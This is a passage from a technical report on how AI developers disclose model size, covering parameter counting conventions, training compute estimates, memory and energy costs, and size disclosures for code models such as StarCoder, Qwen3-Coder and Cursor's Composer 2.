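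Even the term "non-embedding" has more than one meaning. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) subtracts Vd (vocabulary size times width) only once from the total, so its count still includes the output table. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, leaves out both tables. With a width of 6,144 and a vocabulary of 154,880, each table would have about 0.95 billion parameters. Two such tables would be negligible beside GLM-5's reported total of 744 billion parameters but would add almost 5% to its 40 billion active parameters.

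Counting conventions affect active parameter counts proportionally more than total counts, because active counts are much smaller. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) reports 31.75 billion total and 3.31 billion active parameters for a model that the Indian company Gnani.ai built by further training an NVIDIA model. The active count follows NVIDIA's convention of excluding the input embedding table. Including that table, which has 163,072 tokens at a width of 2,688, raises the active count by 13%, to 3.75 billion. Gnani.ai had also added 32,000 tokens to the vocabulary to represent Indian languages more efficiently, which added 172 million parameters across the input and output tables without changing the layers.

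### Shared tables and extra prediction modules

BLOOM uses the same embedding table for both input and output, an arrangement called tied embeddings, so its 3.6 billion embedding parameters count once. Counting them twice would inflate the total to 179.8 billion. Gnani.ai's model has separate input and output tables, so both count toward its total. A reader who knows only a model's width and vocabulary size can't tell whether its embeddings are tied.

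DeepSeek-V3's parameter count also depends on whether it includes an extra module. DeepSeek trained the model with this module to predict one more token ahead, and the module can also speed up text generation. In its documentation of the model's files, DeepSeek lists 671 billion parameters for the main model and 11.5 billion that belong to the module alone. Together they have 682.5 billion distinct parameters. The module also uses the main model's embedding and output tables, which have 0.9 billion parameters each and are already included in the main model's count.

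DeepSeek's download instructions give a third total for the same release. The table there lists 671 billion parameters, but a note below it gives the total size on Hugging Face as 685 billion, which is 671 billion for the main model plus 14 billion for the module. Most of the gap between 11.5 and 14 billion probably comes from counting the two shared tables a second time.

*GLM-5* and the report on its predecessor, *GLM-4.5* (2025), both include the corresponding module in their totals. A table in the earlier report lists GLM-4.5's 355 billion parameters beside DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, although the two figures follow different rules. By the GLM rule, DeepSeek-V3 would have 671 − 1.8 + 11.5 ≈ 681 billion. The difference is too small to affect the comparison, and the table's caption gives the rule for the GLM models, so readers can make the correction.

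Developers can also miscount. An early version of DeepSeek's file documentation gave 36.7 billion active parameters, including both tables. The repository's edit history shows a later change labeled "fix the calculation of act params". Outsiders are unlikely to guess the counting rule behind a figure if the developer doesn't state it, since even developers sometimes have to correct the active counts of their own models.

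### Adapters and "effective" sizes

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a model whose own parameters stay fixed. A common design adds two matrices, of sizes d × r and r × d, beside a large d × d matrix, where r is a small number. For BLOOM, where d = 14,336, an adapter with r = 16 has 2 × 14,336 × 16 = 458,752 parameters, while the matrix beside it has 206 million. Adapting two matrices in each of BLOOM's 70 layers would add 64 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model.

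The developer could then distribute the 64 million parameters as a separate file, which is useless without the other 176 billion. Or it could multiply the thin matrices together and add the result to the large ones, which leaves the model with as many parameters as before. A clear size entry would name the base model, give the adapter's parameter count and state whether the developer has merged the two.

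"Effective" sizes cause larger discrepancies. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* states that the parameter counts in model names such as E2B, where "E" stands for "effective", are lower than the true totals. Google kept the label for its open-weight Gemma 4 models. The Gemma 4 model card lists E2B at 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion "with embeddings".

The difference comes mostly from an unusual design in which every layer has its own small embedding for each token. According to the technical report, these extra tables hold 2.34 billion parameters. The ordinary embedding table has 0.4 billion and the core of the model has 1.87 billion, which together make up the effective 2.3 billion. All three total only 4.6 billion, so the 5.1 billion must also include the image and audio encoders. The card's figure of 30.7 billion for the largest Gemma 4 model excludes its image encoder.

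Google defends the effective figure by saying that the extra tables are used only for quick lookups, so the model runs about as fast as an ordinary one with 2.3 billion parameters. The label is misleading about memory, though. The technical report lists 4.6 gigabytes for the text part of E2B at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, which covers only the effective parameters. Loading the extra tables as well would take about 9.2 gigabytes. Google warns in its developer guide that loading the weights takes more memory than the effective count suggests. The card is clear because it gives both figures, but someone who sees only the name "E2B" would underestimate its size by more than half.

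### Why quantization leaves the count unchanged

Quantization rounds each parameter to a coarser value but removes none, so the parameter count stays the same. Willison measured DeepSeek-V3's files at 687.9 gigabytes for 685 billion parameters, almost exactly one byte each. At 16 bits each, the same parameters would fill about 1,370 gigabytes.

File size alone can be a poor guide to the number of parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight mixture-of-experts models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, but its file is only 60.8 gibibytes (about 65 gigabytes). Someone who assumed the usual 16 bits per parameter would estimate about 33 billion parameters.

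The card contains enough information to resolve this. OpenAI stores the experts at an average of 4.25 bits per parameter. Their roughly 114.7 billion parameters take up about 61 gigabytes, and the other 2.1 billion add about 4 gigabytes if stored at 16 bits each. The sum matches the file size.

Quantized files often contain extra numbers. DeepSeek's has one scaling factor for every block of 128 × 128 parameters, which software uses to convert the rounded values back. A parameter count should exclude these factors because they are part of the storage format.

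### A breakdown that adds up

The gpt-oss card also has one of the better published breakdowns of a model's size:

| Part | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward networks, including experts | 114.71B | 19.12B |
| Attention | 0.96B | 0.64B |
| Embedding and output tables | 1.16B | 1.16B |
| Total, as published | 116.83B | 20.91B |
| Active, as published | 5.13B | 3.61B |

The rows for the larger model add up to exactly 116.83 billion parameters. Those for the smaller model add up to 20.92 billion, which differs from the published total only because of rounding.

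A reader can also check individual rows against the architecture. Both models have a width of 2,880 and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so one table has 0.58 billion parameters. The published 1.16 billion is twice that, which confirms that the embedding and output tables are separate. The standard formula for attention parameters, 4d² per layer, where d is the width, doesn't fit these models because they have 64 query heads but only eight key and value heads, each with 64 dimensions. The query and output matrices have 2,880 × 4,096 parameters each, and the key and value matrices have 2,880 × 512 each. The total is 26.5 million per layer, or 0.96 billion over 36 layers, which matches the published figure. The standard formula would have given 1.19 billion, almost a quarter too many.

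The components also add up to the reported active count. The larger model uses four of its 128 experts for each token, or 1/32 of the first row, which is 3.58 billion. Attention adds 0.96 billion. The output table adds another 0.58 billion, since OpenAI states that it counts this table as active but not the embedding table. These sum to 5.12 billion, and the remaining 0.01 billion is about the size of the router, which every token uses in full.

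OpenAI could have improved the table slightly by listing embedding and output parameters on separate rows. It does state its rule for counting active parameters, without which the 5.13 billion figure would be hard to reproduce. The card also explains that "120b" and "20b" are names chosen for simplicity. Other developers' model names are just as approximate. Google's 26B-A4B has 25.2 billion parameters, and Gnani.ai's 30B-A3B has 31.75 billion.

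The four mixture-of-experts models with the clearest documentation follow three different rules for active parameters:

| Model | Tables in the total | Tables in the active count | Extra prediction module |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Both | Output only | None listed |
| Gnani.ai's 30B-A3B (Raj and colleagues) | Both | Output only | None listed |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | Both | Both, in the early documentation | Left out |
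| GLM-5 (*GLM-5*) | Neither | Neither | Included |

None of these rules is wrong, but the differences show why Bommasani and colleagues want developers to state their methodology.

### What counts as "the model" in a product?

A product often contains neural networks besides the one that writes the answers. One common addition is a draft model, a small network that proposes several tokens at once for the large model to accept or reject. The standard implementation speeds up the large model without changing the distribution of its answers. Gemma 4 comes with draft models of 76 to 500 million parameters, which the technical report lists in a separate column. Listing them separately is sensible because a draft model affects speed and memory, but leaving it out does not change the main model.

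DeepSeek-V3's prediction module can do the same job, and DeepSeek also leaves it out of the headline parameter count. *GLM-5* includes such a module in its count. The argument for including it is that the developer trains the module with the rest of the network and releases them together. Either choice works if the report gives the module's size separately.

There are good reasons to leave a safety classifier, or filter, out of a model's parameter count, even though it changes what users see. OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a model card instead of a system card because many other organizations will build the models into their own systems, with their own safeguards. A total that included OpenAI's classifiers would be wrong for most of those systems. Google DeepMind ran its safety tests on Gemma 4 without safety filters, so the test results and the parameter counts both describe the model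 alone. If a developer tested its model with a filter, the report should list the filter as a component, because readers would otherwise attribute the results to the model alone.

A product may also have a router that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Unlike the router inside a mixture-of-experts model, this router chooses among complete models. Suppose it sends 80% of requests to a model with 10 billion parameters and 20% to one with 200 billion. The average is 48 billion, but neither model is that size. The total of 210 billion is useful for planning memory but doesn't describe the model behind any particular answer. The developer would need to report the size of each model and, ideally, tell users which one answered.

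### The figures that a report needs

For a language model, four items are enough to remove these ambiguities:

- The total number of parameters, including the embedding and output tables, with any shared table counted once.
- The number of active parameters per token, with a note on which of the two tables it includes, or a statement that the model is dense.
- The number of embedding parameters, and whether the output has a table of its own.
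- The size of any part of the release that the total leaves out, such as a prediction module or a draft model, or a statement that there is none.

For gpt-oss-120b, the entry could read, "The model has 116.83 billion parameters, of which 5.13 billion are active per token. The active count includes the output table but not the embedding table. The two tables are separate and have 0.58 billion parameters each. The total covers the whole release." A reader could then add 0.58 billion to get 5.71 billion with both tables counted as active, or subtract 0.58 billion to get 4.55 billion with neither counted, as *GLM-5* does.

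## What can outsiders assess once they know a model's size?

A regulator can use a model's active parameter count to estimate how much computation went into training it, and a hospital that wants to run the model on its own servers can use the total parameter count to work out how much memory to buy. The common objection that neither count is a good measure of what a model can do is largely right about reasoning ability but much less so about factual knowledge. Several calculations based on model size don't depend on capability.

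### Training compute

Policymakers use training compute as a rough sign of how capable a model may be and how much its developer spent on it. For most language models, outsiders can estimate it with a rule from Kaplan and colleagues:

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Two are for the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token as it does in normal use. About four more are for the backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight model for code, explains why the backward pass takes about twice as many. For each layer, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the weights, in order to adjust them, and how it depends on the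 layer's inputs, in order to carry the calculation back to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model has 37 billion active parameters. The estimate is therefore

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using the total of 671 billion parameters would give an estimate of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. That error would wrongly put the model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but still below the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, advises counting only active parameters, because the experts that a token skips perform no computation on it.

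DeepSeek's hardware figures provide an independent check on the estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company reports 2.664 million GPU hours for this stage of training, or about 9.6 billion GPU seconds. Its Nvidia H800 GPUs have about the same peak speed as the better-known H100, which Erben and colleagues put near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits. DeepSeek used both formats. At full speed, the GPUs could have done about 1 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits or 2 × 10²⁵ at 8 bits. The estimate is 34% of the first figure and 17% of the second, which is plausible because language model training typically reaches 20% to 60% of peak speed. The mistaken figure of 6 × 10²⁵ would have required the GPUs to run at three times their peak 8-bit speed.

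The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, so it slightly underestimates training compute. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the model's training at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion by the rule. For Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the rule and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Both gaps are well within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers.

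Architecture determines whether the shortcut is safe. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the comparison term because it is small when a model's width is well above a twelfth of the length of its training texts. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168 and trained mainly on texts of 4,096 tokens, a twelfth of which is 341. If it had trained mainly on texts of 128,000 tokens, the threshold would have been 10,667, which is more than its width, and the shortcut would have failed. The shortcut also fails for convolutional networks, an older design for images that reuses the same parameters at every position in the picture. A convolutional layer with 36,864 parameters can use each of them about 50,000 times on a 224 × 224 image. A forward pass through it then takes 3.7 billion operations, while two operations per parameter would give 74,000.

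The rule also needs a token count, which many developers withhold. Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about in 2025. AI21 Labs published a compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but did not publish one in 2025. A reader who knows only a model's size can still calculate how much training data would put it over a legal compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 45 trillion tokens, and a dense model with 405 billion parameters would reach it after about 4.1 trillion.

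*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, so an outside check is valuable. Regulators may not need the parameter count for that check. Erben and colleagues recommend that they rely mainly on hardware records, which developers usually consider less sensitive than architecture and data, and use the 6ND estimate as a cross-check. But that advice is for an authority that can demand such records. The public usually depends on what developers publish, and a few published numbers make compute estimates much more precise. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a public database of AI models, gives a 90% range of a factor of three either way for values based on reported details. For GPT-4, whose compute Epoch AI estimated from secondhand reports of training time and hardware, the range is a factor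 of 31 either way.

### Whether a model fits on the available hardware

A company or auditor that wants to run a model needs enough memory to hold all its parameters, which take two bytes each at 16-bit precision or one byte each at 8-bit. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) breaks DeepSeek-V3 down by layer. Most of the layers have 11.5 billion parameters each, so a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold three of them at 16-bit precision. An engineer splitting the model across many GPUs needs these per-layer counts.

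Yang and Armour (2026) tested 86 models at the University of Oxford for *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*. Their equipment is a good guide to what a well-equipped academic group can run. It ranged from a consumer GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory to a workstation GPU with 96 and a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. They allowed 512 of the server's 640 gigabytes for the weights and kept the rest for processing text.

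| Model | Total parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 8 bits | Smallest of these machines that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 18 GB | 9 GB | Consumer GPU |
| The larger Granite 4 | 30B | 60 GB | 30 GB | Workstation GPU, at 16 bits |
| BLOOM | 176B | 352 GB | 176 GB | Eight-GPU server, at 16 bits |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | Eight-GPU server, at 8 bits |
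| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | None |

Yang and Armour stopped at 400 billion parameters because larger open-weight models were beyond their compute budget. An auditor with similar equipment can tell from DeepSeek-V3's size that running it would require a second server, stronger quantization or a slower method. Zhao and colleagues describe one slower method, a program that runs the whole model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a roughly $10,000 server with a single consumer GPU. Yang and Armour's competition mathematics test has 60 problems, with four attempts at each and up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. On that server, the test would take at most four and a half days, but a large set of tests could take months.

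Auditors who use a compressed copy or a different machine also need to know whether their results will match the developer's. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of models at 16 and 8 bits, and the median change in average score was a drop of 0.15 points. Moving the same model between types of GPU changed scores by a median of 0.4 to 0.7 points. Someone checking a developer's claims about mathematics or coding can therefore use a smaller machine with some confidence. The tests did not cover refusals of dangerous requests, so a safety auditor would have to check separately whether quantization changes them.

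If an auditor knows a closed model's parameter count, they can tell in advance what hardware the developer will have to provide for a secure audit. The count alone doesn't let them run the model.

### What architecture adds

A law firm that wants a model to read very long contracts has to budget for more than the weights. While a model works through a text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store is called the KV cache. For a standard transformer, its size per token in bytes is

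2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 is for keys and values. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers and eight key-value heads with 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that makes 327,680 bytes per token, or about 42 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens.

The parameter count would not have revealed this. The model has 64 query heads, and someone who assumed it had as many key-value heads would estimate 336 gigabytes, eight times too much, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). Ranking models by parameter count can even put their cache sizes in the wrong order. Llama-2-13B is much smaller but has a separate key-value head for every query head. It needs 0.82 megabytes per token according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), two and a half times as much as Llama-3-70B. DeepSeek-V3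 is larger than either but compresses its keys and values. Zhao and colleagues give its cache as 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. At 128,000 tokens, that is 9 gigabytes against 66.

The architecture entry "decoder-only transformer" fits all four of these models. To estimate how much memory long inputs use, a reader also needs to know the number of layers, the number and size of the key-value heads, and any compression of the keys and values.

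Auditors also need to know a model's architecture to choose their methods. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a technique that looks for signs of distillation in how a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens, with a reported accuracy above 94%. A dense model has no router, so an auditor would need a different technique or the indirect version that the technique's developers made for models they could only query. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) raises a broader problem with neuromorphic systems, which imitate the brain. Current audit frameworks assume that a model's weights stay fixed and that an auditor can record them, so a parameter count would mean less for a system that changes its connections as it runs.

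### Energy and running costs

For dense models in the same family, energy per token rises with size, but much more slowly than the parameter count. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3 family increased energy per token by a factor of 7.3. The paper says energy rises faster than the parameter count, but these figures show the opposite.

Both total and active parameter counts matter when estimating the energy use of a mixture-of-experts model. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports energy measurements for 46 models on data-center GPUs. A dense Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts Qwen 3 model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. The active counts alone would suggest a tenfold difference. Another mixture-of-experts model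 in the family, with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters, used more energy than the dense model despite its lower active count, because it had to run on more GPUs.

On small devices, the total parameter count may matter more. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) tested OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion total and 1.3 billion active parameters, on a Jetson, a compact Nvidia computer. OLMoE used 2.1 times as much energy per token as a dense model with 1 billion parameters. The paper concludes that energy use on such devices follows total parameters rather than active ones. Its figures support a weaker claim, because 2.1 falls between the ratio of active parameters (1.3) and the ratio of total parameters (6.9), and is closer to the active ratio.

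The energy a model uses per task depends on how many tokens it generates as well as the energy it uses per token. Chung and colleagues ran one model, the dense Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, on ordinary conversation and on problems that required reasoning. An average reply used 95 joules in conversation and 2,192 joules on the problems, mostly because the answers were 11 times as long. Across models, Yang and Armour found that the ranking by energy had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.79 with the ranking by tokens generated, but only 0.28 to 0.52 with the ranking by active parameters, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly. Token counts were not fully reliable either, since two Gemma models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy.

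Energy use also depends on quantization and workload. In Yang and Armour's tests on fully loaded machines, 8-bit versions used about a quarter less energy than 16-bit ones. But Chung and colleagues found that when a machine handled only 8 to 16 requests at once, the 8-bit version used 13% to 56% more energy in all seven comparisons. Spare memory can also reduce energy use by allowing more requests to run at once. In one of Chung and colleagues' tests, a single GPU running gpt-oss-120b could handle only 64 requests at once, while two GPUs could handle 2,048 and used less energy.

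*The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) proposes a measure that takes more of this into account. It combines the time the computer takes with "active bytes", the amount of weight and cache data the computer has to read for each token it produces. To calculate active bytes, an outsider would need the parameter counts, the number of bits per parameter and the design of the attention layers. A report can include all three, but the time has to be measured.

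Size is an even weaker guide to the energy use of image and video generators, many of which start from random noise and refine it in repeated steps. Chung and colleagues found that Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps while the larger model ran 28.

A customer can use parameter counts to roughly compare how much electricity similar language models use on the same machine. To predict an electricity bill, the customer needs to run a trial on their own tasks.

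### Comparing models fairly

If a model trained with a developer's new method beats an older model but is also ten times as large, the method may have contributed nothing. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a model's parameters reduced its loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by about 5%. Making a model of the same size wider and shallower had little effect, even when the ratio of width to depth changed 40-fold. Their models were small by current standards, but the result shows why researchers control for size before crediting anything else.

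*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the size a standard reference model would need to match the model's performance, divided by the model's actual size. A model with 10 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 20 billion has a density of 2. Outsiders can't calculate this for a model whose size is undisclosed.

For mixture-of-experts models, the comparison depends on which parameter count the reader uses. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the other open models of late 2024, including Llama 3.1 405B. By active parameters, DeepSeek-V3 is one-eleventh the size of the Llama model, so the result looks like a large gain in efficiency. By total parameters, it is 1.7 times larger, so to a user short of memory it is a bigger model that performs better. Both comparisons are fair, but the first is about compute and the second is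 about memory.

### The case that size says little about capability

One argument against relying on size figures is that models improve quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* estimates that the best capability density among open models doubles about every 3.3 months, although the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. At that pace, a model with under 6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter model released a year earlier, so a parameter count without a release date would be nearly meaningless as a sign of ability.

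Distillation weakens the link further, because a model can acquire skills from another model. DeepSeek, for example, used a model from its R1 series to improve DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. The student model's size and its training compute, as estimated by the 6ND rule, don't reflect the work that went into the teacher model.

Many models can also reason at length before they answer, which changes their ability without changing their parameters. Yang and Armour tested 44 pairs in which the same model ran with and without this "thinking" mode. Thinking raised the average score by a median of 4.5 points and multiplied energy use by 3.7. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, but thinking lowered the score in eight of the 44 pairs, in some cases because long answers ran into the length limit. On a mathematics test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last of four models when that limit was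 32,000 tokens and first when it was set to its highest value.

The best evidence on how far this argument goes comes from Li, who compared the published scores of open-weight models with their sizes. R² is the share of the variation in scores that size accounts for, with size on a logarithmic scale:

| Test | What it mainly measures | Models | R² with size | Gain per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
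| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level scientific reasoning | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |

On GPQA Diamond, size accounts for only about half of the variation in scores, and models score about 24 points higher than models of the same size released a year earlier. The objection therefore holds for this kind of ability, but not for factual recall, where size accounts for most of the variation and newer models do hardly better than older ones of the same size.

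The SimpleQA result rests on only ten models, but Li found the same pattern in a much larger test of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The test had 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a particular museum opened. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Scores at a given size did not detectably improve over time, whereas the trend in capability density would have predicted a gain of about 1.3 points a month. Li argues that better training can teach a small model to reason more efficiently, but the model can't work out an arbitrary date from other knowledge. It has to store the date, and earlier research suggests that a model can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

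For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. That makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts, including those the model doesn't use for a given token. The total is therefore the more useful count for a buyer who wants a model to answer obscure questions from memory. Total size matters less if the model can search the web, and Li excluded scores obtained with search from the comparison with published tests.

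### Which uses survive the objection

Better data can improve a model's answers without changing how much space the model takes up. Calculations of memory, cache size and training compute still hold in that case, because they describe only the work a computer has to do.

Inferences drawn from training compute are less certain. Erben and colleagues accept that compute has become less closely linked to capability as developers have turned to longer reasoning and to training data written by other models. They still consider it the best proxy available before a model's release, but recommend using it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. An estimate from the 6ND rule is good enough for that purpose, but not for ranking two models of similar size.

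People should not use size to rank models by general ability when they can test the models directly. Size is more useful for research, partly because the objection itself depends on knowing it. Capability density has the parameter count as its denominator, and Li could measure progress at a fixed size only because developers had published their models' sizes. All 93 models in Li's main analysis were open-weight. Researchers can't yet use disclosed figures to test whether the leading closed models follow the same pattern.

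## How have developers of code models disclosed size?

A code model is a language model specialized in writing and editing computer programs. Many developers make one by training an existing model further on code, so it usually has the same size and architecture as that model. A coding product may run several models, which complicates size disclosure.

### Early code models, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI's Codex is the oldest of the well-known code models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes a family of Codex models with 12 million to 12 billion parameters. It names GPT-3 as their starting point and refers readers to GPT-3 for the architecture. It also states that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, ran on a separate production version of Codex. Copilot users therefore could not assume that the 12 billion figure, which described the research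 model, also applied to the product.

BigCode, an open research collaboration supported by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released StarCoder in May 2023. The paper, *StarCoder* (2023), reports 15.5 billion parameters and enough detail to check that count. The model has 40 layers, a width of 6,144 and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Its 48 query heads share a single key-value head of dimension 128, which saves memory on long files.

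| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 40 × 2 × 6,144² | 3.02B |
| Shared keys and values | 40 × 2 × 6,144 × 128 | 0.06B |
| Feed-forward networks | 40 × 8 × 6,144² | 12.08B |
| Token and position tables | (49,152 + 8,192) × 6,144 | 0.35B |
| Sum | | 15.51B |

The standard formula, which assumes a key-value head for every query head, would give 18.4 billion, almost a fifth too many.

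Meta's *Code Llama* (2023) covers models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, and Meta added one with 70 billion in January 2024. Each size came in general, Python and instruction-following versions. Meta named Llama 2 as the base, so most of the architecture was already public. The exception was the 34-billion-parameter size, because Meta had released the code model but never the Llama 2 model it was built from.

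### StarCoder in the 2024 Index

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) treated BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow as a single developer with StarCoder as its flagship. StarCoder was the only one of the 14 flagships in that edition built specifically for code. In the 2023 edition, Hugging Face's flagship was BLOOMZ, a general language model.

StarCoder's public documentation exceeded the Index's requirements for components, size and architecture. It identified a single decoder, gave the model's size to three significant figures and described the design in enough detail to rebuild it. The 14 developers earned 61% of the points in the part of the Index about models, compared with 65% for distribution and use, so a code model with this much detail was better documented than most.

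The joint report also made clear whose answers it contained. Three organizations had contributed to StarCoder, but readers had one document to consult, and the developers had checked it before publication.

### Open-weight code models since 2025

Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, released in July 2025, is a mixture-of-experts family. The model card for the larger version lists 480 billion total and 35 billion active parameters, 62 layers, and 160 experts, eight of which are active for each token. The smaller version has 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters, 48 layers, and 128 experts. The name "Qwen3-Coder" alone could therefore refer to either of two models, one with almost 16 times as many total parameters as the other.

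These cards explain much more than the early papers had to, since Codex, StarCoder and Code Llama were all dense. But they omit the width, the vocabulary size and the number of values per attention head, which are in the configuration files. Anyone estimating memory for a large codebase needs the number of values per head. The cards also don't state which embedding tables the active parameter counts include. They describe the training as "pretraining and post-training", so a reader can't tell from them whether Alibaba started from one of its general Qwen3 models.

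Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is included here because other developers build on it. Moonshot's model card lists 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active parameters. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarized Moonshot's documentation, lists 384 experts and 61 layers for the Kimi K2 design, which K2.5 follows. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gives K2.5's total more precisely as 1.04 trillion, a difference of 40 billion parameters, which is more than the larger Granite 4 model has in total.

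### Closed coding products

OpenAI's 2021 paper gave the size of the original Codex models, but the company doesn't publish the size of the closed models it now calls Codex. Anthropic also doesn't publish the size of the Claude models that many programmers use. Both companies scored zero on basic model properties in the 2025 Index.

Undisclosed model sizes also make it harder for competitors to compare efficiency. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's own model with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and others. It notes that token counts are not enough to compare efficiency, because the models differ in active parameters. Without the rivals' figures, Cursor compared the cost per task instead. Customers care about cost, but for a rival's model it depends on the price the company charges, so it may reflect a discount or a high margin as well as the amount of computation.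 Cursor could only describe its model as "likely smaller" than closed models of similar ability.

### Cursor and the Kimi base model

When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it credited the improvement to the company's first continued pretraining run, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here*. "Continued" implied an earlier model, but Cursor did not name it. Users then found references to Kimi and asked Cursor about them.

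Moonshot replied on 20 March in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in full. Moonshot congratulated Cursor, said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation", and said Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed within days that Kimi K2.5 was the base model. The technical report, published later that month, gave the model's size as 1.04 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters.

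Kimi K2.5's license may have given Cursor a second reason to name the model. A clause quoted by a user on Cursor's forum, in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the Kimi name prominently. In its statement, Moonshot did not accuse Cursor of breaking any terms, and a separate commercial agreement could have replaced that clause.

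Robinson responded that Cursor had done most of the work itself. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports his claim as being that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports it as a quarter of the pretraining, which excludes reinforcement learning. If eWeek's version is right, Cursor spent about three times as much compute as Moonshot, and an estimate based on Moonshot's training alone would be too low by a factor of about four.

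Cursor's further training is a good reason to credit it with much of the model's ability. The training matters little for the size entry, though, because it changed the values of Kimi's parameters but not their number. Anyone who knew that the base model was Kimi could therefore find out almost everything about the new model's size and architecture.

Naming the base also lets readers see what the extra training achieved. Cursor's report gives these scores, with Moonshot's own results for Kimi K2.5 where they exist:

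| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's internal test) | 36.0 | None | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

Composer 2's gain over its base model is large on Cursor's own test and on Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests software repairs in several programming languages, the gain is very small when measured against Moonshot's figure, and Cursor describes the two models' performance as similar. A reader who didn't know the base model could have compared Composer 2 only with its predecessors, Composer 1 and 1.5, which appear in the same table of results without their sizes.

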